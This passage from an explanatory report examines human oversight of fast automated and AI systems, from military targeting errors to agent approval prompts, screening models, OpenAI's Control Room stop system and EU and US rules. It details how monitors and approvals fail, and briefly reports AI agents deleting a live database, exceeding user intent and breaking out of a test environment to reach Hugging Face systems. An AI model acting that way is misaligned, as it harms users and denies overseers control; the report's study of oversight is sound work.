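The cause of the strike is disputed, and the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time to finalise targets, and that some staff relied too heavily on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The New Indian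 Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that people kept the final authority and that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided to attack the school.

The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Information that could have corrected the listing already existed. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that satellite images showed a dividing wall by about 2017 and a football field a year later. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database.

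Reviewers who spent more time with the targeting database would therefore have seen the same wrong label, but a few minutes with a recent image might have been enough to correct it. The building couldn't move, so delaying the strike until the next day would probably have had little downside, although commanders often want to hit many targets at once while they still have surprise. If haste did contribute, much of it came from the order for a massive opening assault rather than from any need to match a machine's speed.

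### Delay or knowledge?

The table separates what waiting alone did, or would have done, from what somebody needed to know.

| Case | Benefit from waiting alone | Knowledge that helped or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 false alarm | Little | Raw satellite data showed no launches |
| 1983 false alarm | Some, as radars continued to show nothing | A real attack would involve far more than five missiles |
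| 1995 rocket | Large, as its path became clear | Satellites showed no launches from US missile fields |
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably decisive | The crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace |
| F/A-18, 2003 | None from the standby step | The officer didn't realise that the order would fire a missile |
| Minab, 2026 | Probably little | The note and newer images never reached the targeting database |

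Simply waiting helped most when the object was moving and its path would soon reveal what it was. A building looks the same an hour later, so extra time helps only if somebody uses it to find better information. These six well-known cases are not a representative sample, so they can't show which kind of benefit is more common.

### Would a five-second minimum help?

US weapons policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify how much time that takes. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would exempt systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it when they had an operational need.

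Viteznik acknowledges that a five-second delay could give an advantage to an enemy that doesn't have one, but for most planned strikes the delay would matter little. Even if one person reviewed 1,000 targets one after another, the rule would add less than an hour and a half. It would also prevent a design in which the machine's recommendation and the permission to fire arrive together.

The evidence for choosing five seconds is weak. The lower limit comes from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. Viteznik interprets these studies as showing that people need about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding and gain little after seven. But driving is a familiar task, and takeover times vary so much that roughly one driver in 13 still wouldn't have touched the controls after five seconds.

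The upper limit comes from research in which people identified targets less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. That research measures the harm from old information, so it doesn't show that people do worse when they have ten seconds to think and an up-to-date display.

Viteznik also cites the Tornado, saying that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. But the British inquiry, which had access to witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. That is about 12 times the proposed five-second minimum, and they still fired. The Israeli officer's 20 seconds per target was four times the minimum. The rule would therefore have changed neither decision, though Viteznik calls it a floor and expects commanders to require longer where civilians are at risk.

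Commanders are most likely to use the waiver when they feel rushed, which is also when people are most likely to accept a machine's recommendation unchecked. Sometimes the urgency is real, as in a ballistic missile attack, but sometimes it exists only because someone has set a demanding schedule.

Timing reviewers as they do the actual job would give a better-founded minimum review time. Experimenters could plant known errors among realistic recommendations, vary the time allowed, and record how many errors reviewers caught and how many good recommendations they refused. If reviewers caught 10% of the errors in five seconds, 60% in two minutes and hardly any more after that, the case for a two-minute minimum would be strong wherever the target could wait. If they caught 10% however long they had, they would need better information, and a longer minimum would only delay the decision.

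## How can people control systems that act too fast to supervise?

Nobody can check every action of a machine that acts many times a second, but people can still control it by making the important decisions when they have time to think. The table compares five ways of doing this.

| Method | What the person decides | Time the person has | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | What the system may do | Days or months, before it runs | The limit is wrong or out of date |
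| Automatic safe state | What the system does if nobody answers | Days or months, before it runs | There is nowhere safe to stop |
| Selective approval | Whether a slow or irreversible action goes ahead | As long as the action can wait | The person approves without looking |
| Review afterwards | What to repair and what to change | Until the harm spreads or recurs | The harm is permanent |
| Kill switch | Whether to stop everything | Until the harm becomes serious | The order comes too late, or stopping does harm |

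The methods work better together. At Citigroup, for example, a slow selling schedule limited the damage while the trader found and cancelled the mistaken order.

### Limits set in advance

For an AI agent, a limit might be a spending cap, a list of permitted commands or a sandbox, which is a closed-off part of a computer from which the agent can't reach live systems. The best evidence that limits help comes from fixed-rule systems such as those used in trading, where a hard block on order value would have prevented Citigroup's error. Similarly, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds couldn't have done so if its credentials hadn't allowed it to.

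A limit that is too tight interferes with ordinary work, so people loosen it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users often loosen limits too much. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

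Limits also go out of date, so someone needs the authority to change them quickly, as Waymo's staff now can during a power cut.

### A safe state to fall back on

A system can enter a safe state automatically when something goes wrong and nobody responds. Claude Code, for example, returns control to the user after its automatic check has repeatedly blocked the agent, or ends the process if no user is present. A half-finished coding task can usually wait, so stopping does little harm.

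*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, argues that an agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that relies on a distracted supervisor. That is plausible, given how slowly people take over from automated cars, but the paper does not compare the two kinds of agent in the field. It calls for evidence that the agent can halt, limit damage, preserve important data and undo its changes.

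Halting alone may not be enough. An agent that stops after withdrawing money from one account but before depositing it in another leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started. Programmers can often avoid this by grouping steps so that either all take effect or none do. Some systems have no safe state. Security software that switches itself off in uncertain cases, for instance, leaves the network undefended.

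### Approval for the few actions that matter

Approving every action takes a lot of time, most of it spent on harmless requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* instead sorts agents' actions into 12 classes, mainly by how easily someone can reverse them. A bank can discard a draft email but can't recall a completed payment. The paper considers an agent that works alone but can only read data less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. The read-only agent would be riskier if the data were sensitive.

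Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds approving each one would need 2.8 hours. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, the reviewer would have four to check. They could spend five minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes.

Many agents can wait that long. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of surveyed agents had response-time limits of minutes or longer, and only 5 of 20 interview case studies needed an immediate response. Those five included voice agents, which must keep up with a conversation. For most of the others, the number of requests is likely to be a bigger problem than the time each one takes.

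Selective approval depends on the software identifying dangerous actions and explaining them clearly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not the files it would change.

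*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a design from the software company LangChain that lets the reviewer edit a proposed action as well as accept or reject it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can work freely inside a sandbox and ask for permission only when it needs to go outside it.

A refusal should also make clear what the person objects to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on using another method. That helps if the person disliked only the original method, but not if they wanted the agent to drop the idea.

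### How often users approve, and how long they take

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure in its earlier article on auto mode was 93%. Neither figure proves that users aren't checking the commands, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were bad, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they are willing to refuse. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas few have a preference about a routine command. A plan also gives them something they can judge when changing course is still easy. In an experiment, Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and the testers approved most of them. This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

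In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. A developer who reads every line of the finished program may therefore still approve a command that deletes data without reviewing it closely, and that command might leave no trace in the code.

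Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers check more carefully either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, and some other difference between the groups may explain the result. The survey also relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour. Still, it doesn't support the idea that warning people about incidents is enough to make them check.

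Researchers have published little on how long each approval takes. The closest figures come from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), which reports on CowPilot, a web agent that works alongside its user. On standard tasks, people spent an average of 23.9 seconds intervening and the agent spent 93.1 seconds working. On tasks that people chose themselves, the averages were 13.8 and 71.7 seconds. Human intervention made up about 20% of the combined time on the standard tasks and 16% on the self-chosen ones.

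These totals cover a whole task, so a single approval would usually take less time. They exclude the time people spent watching. Users were neutral on whether the agent had helped them finish sooner, and the paper notes that having to watch each step slowed the work down.

### What automated screening changes

Automated screening lets software decide most requests in place of the user. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reading and edits within the project. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a separate AI model, which makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If that judgement is no, the model reasons about the case before making a final decision. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it.

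The second look reduces the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also lets more dangerous actions through, and how many depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 commands from Anthropic staff's ordinary work | n/a | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | n/a |
| Plainly dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | n/a |
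| 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

The last row comes from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, whose work is summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* They gave the agent jobs such as cleaning up old versions of code, and varied how clearly they told it what it could change. Their result is consistent with Anthropic's, because a plainly dangerous command is much easier to recognise than one whose danger depends on what the user meant. The 17% figure represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%.

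Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the screening model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. This suggests that software should block obviously destructive commands, which it can do more reliably than a tired user, while users should clarify what their instructions meant, which they can do in seconds. Developers seem to want this too, since 57% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

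Screening greatly reduces waiting. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Screening may also reduce harm in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

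### When requests outnumber reviewers

A faster machine usually produces more to review and leaves less time to review it. Teams that defend computer networks already have this problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds. The teams couldn't deal with 67% of the alerts and reported that 83% were false.

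If analysts picked alerts at random, these figures would mean that about 510 of 760 real alerts went unanswered each day. Analysts surely choose better than that, and Vectra AI benefits from publicizing the problem because it sells tools for handling alerts. But even a much lower number would be serious.

Conklin and colleagues describe a sailor on a submarine who monitors a network of nearly 1,000 devices while also tracking ships and planning the use of weapons. Some alerts need repairs that the crew can't make at sea, and others never clear. The sailor learns to ignore whole types of alert, which is usually reasonable but disastrous when one is real. An intrusion would do the most damage during the busiest periods, such as when the submarine is sailing near the surface among many other vessels.

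Researchers have proposed software that estimates a submarine sailor's workload from data the submarine already records, including the number of nearby vessels. When the sailor is busy, the software would handle minor alerts itself and show the sailor only the riskiest ones, often as a single step to check instead of a long explanation. It would log everything it handled and sometimes require a human review to keep the sailor in practice. The researchers haven't tested whether these estimates predict how well people review alerts. If they don't, the software could hide an important alert from someone who had time to read it.

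*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseers may also get worse over months, because people who let an agent do the work lose the skills they need to judge it. It recommends rotating shifts, regular practice at the underlying task and interfaces that make overseers stop and think at important points. The argument is strongest for jobs that people once did themselves. Some of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it is uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

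### Review after the event

When people review actions afterward, the system doesn't have to wait for them, and they can look for patterns that no single action would reveal. This approach suits mistakes that people can undo. If they can't undo a mistake, a review can at most prevent the next one.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and makes the same mistake in 1% of them. A reviewer who checks 50 at random each day has a 39% chance of seeing the mistake on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. After five days, the agent has made the mistake about 50 times. Checking more actions, or starting with the riskiest, would shorten the delay.

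OpenAI used this kind of review during a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed and paused access to the model. They turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users better controls before restoring limited access. The case shows that review can lead to changes, though OpenAI gave no figures for how much they reduced the failures.

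Reviewers also need a record of the system's actions and enough time to check them. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions, so the rest might struggle to reconstruct what went wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, where their judgement could make a difference.

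A review achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' three-month study doubted that their comments mattered, and a better interface didn't remove the doubt. They needed to see the AI assistant change in response to their comments.

### OpenAI's 35-second stop

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can halt AI jobs across its research computers. The company stated that a job loses access to further model output at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order to stop it (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*).

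Each research job has an identification number. When the job needs output from a model, the computer running that model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. A stop order revokes that permission. The system stores recent answers to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can continue briefly on an old permission after a stop order. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

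CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to stop. If monitoring software takes two minutes to raise an alarm and a researcher takes five minutes to decide, the whole process takes about seven and a half minutes, and removing the 35 seconds would shorten it by only 8%. But monitoring software can also order a stop itself, and then the 35 seconds could be most of the delay.

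The agents in Tang and colleagues' game tests acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, so they could take between 3 and 12 more actions in that time. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A central stop is therefore more useful against harm that builds up over minutes or hours than against a single destructive command, which needs a limit or an approval beforehand.

Control Room stops the model's output, but the job's other code may keep running, and the stop doesn't undo anything the job has already done. The system covers research, and OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw the models it offers customers. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

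If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every request. This is a sensible safe state for research because a delayed experiment seldom hurts anyone, though one fault could interrupt a lot of work. A hospital that depended on a model to monitor patients would need a backup before it could adopt the same rule.

Stopping can be expensive even when it is safe. OpenAI paused some of its research runs after its agents broke out of a test environment and reached systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It reports that meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delay. Staff may hesitate to use a switch that halts everyone's work, so they are probably more likely to act early if they can stop one job at a time.

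### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate to the system and its risks, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output and override or reverse it. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

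Article 14 sets no time limit for human intervention, so a provider doesn't have to show that an overseer can respond within a particular number of seconds. It does imply that a person can intervene in time, since oversight that always came too late could hardly be effective. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that the Act also requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy, so it doesn't distinguish clearly between approving each action and watching a system that acts alone. Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

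Providers have more time to comply than lawmakers first planned. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect six days earlier. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly.

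A general-purpose coding agent isn't on either list, though one adapted for a listed use could be covered. Technical standards may eventually make the duty more precise. The Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the EU's standards bodies are still preparing them, and that providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law. Response-time tests would fit naturally in those standards.

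### What Directive 3000.09 allows in time-critical defence

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy for weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that follow fixed rules as well as those that use AI.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. An exception covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for ordinary control. To qualify, the weapon must target objects such as missiles, not people, and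 an operator must supervise it.

For these supervised weapons, the directive comes closer than Article 14 to requiring intervention in time. It defines them as systems whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition implies a time limit, but it doesn't give a number or define unacceptable damage. It also can't guarantee that a person will prevent the first wrong shot. The Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado despite having about a minute to decide.

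An autonomous weapon outside this exception doesn't have to give an operator the same chance to intervene if senior officials approve it. It must still finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. These limits are set in advance and depend on the commander foreseeing what the weapon might encounter in that area.

### How to measure compliance

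Neither law sets a numerical test, but a regulator could build one from measurements that organisations can already make. The right test depends on the person's role.

When people approve each action, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the software intercepts before they can do harm, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the paper would classify the system as loosely supervised, regardless of its settings.

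The best of these measures is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Review time can mislead, because an expert may spot a bad payment at a glance while a bored reviewer may wait half a minute and click "approve". Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the share of serious errors caught is much closer to that than review time is.

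When people monitor a system that acts on its own, the paper would measure how long they take to acknowledge a problem and to take competent control, and what the system does in the meantime. A regulator could compare those times with the time budget. Suppose a fault becomes dangerous after 60 seconds, and the operator runs 200 unannounced drills, timing each from the start of the fault until the system is safe. If 12 drills take longer than 60 seconds, the estimated probability of missing the deadline is 6%.

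Even if people respond in time in all 200 drills, the true probability of a late response could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 drills without a late response. Drills can therefore rarely prove that people are fast enough to be the only protection against a disaster, although they can quickly reveal that people are too slow. Where a late response could cause a disaster, a regulator would also have to test the automatic limits and the safe state with nobody responding.
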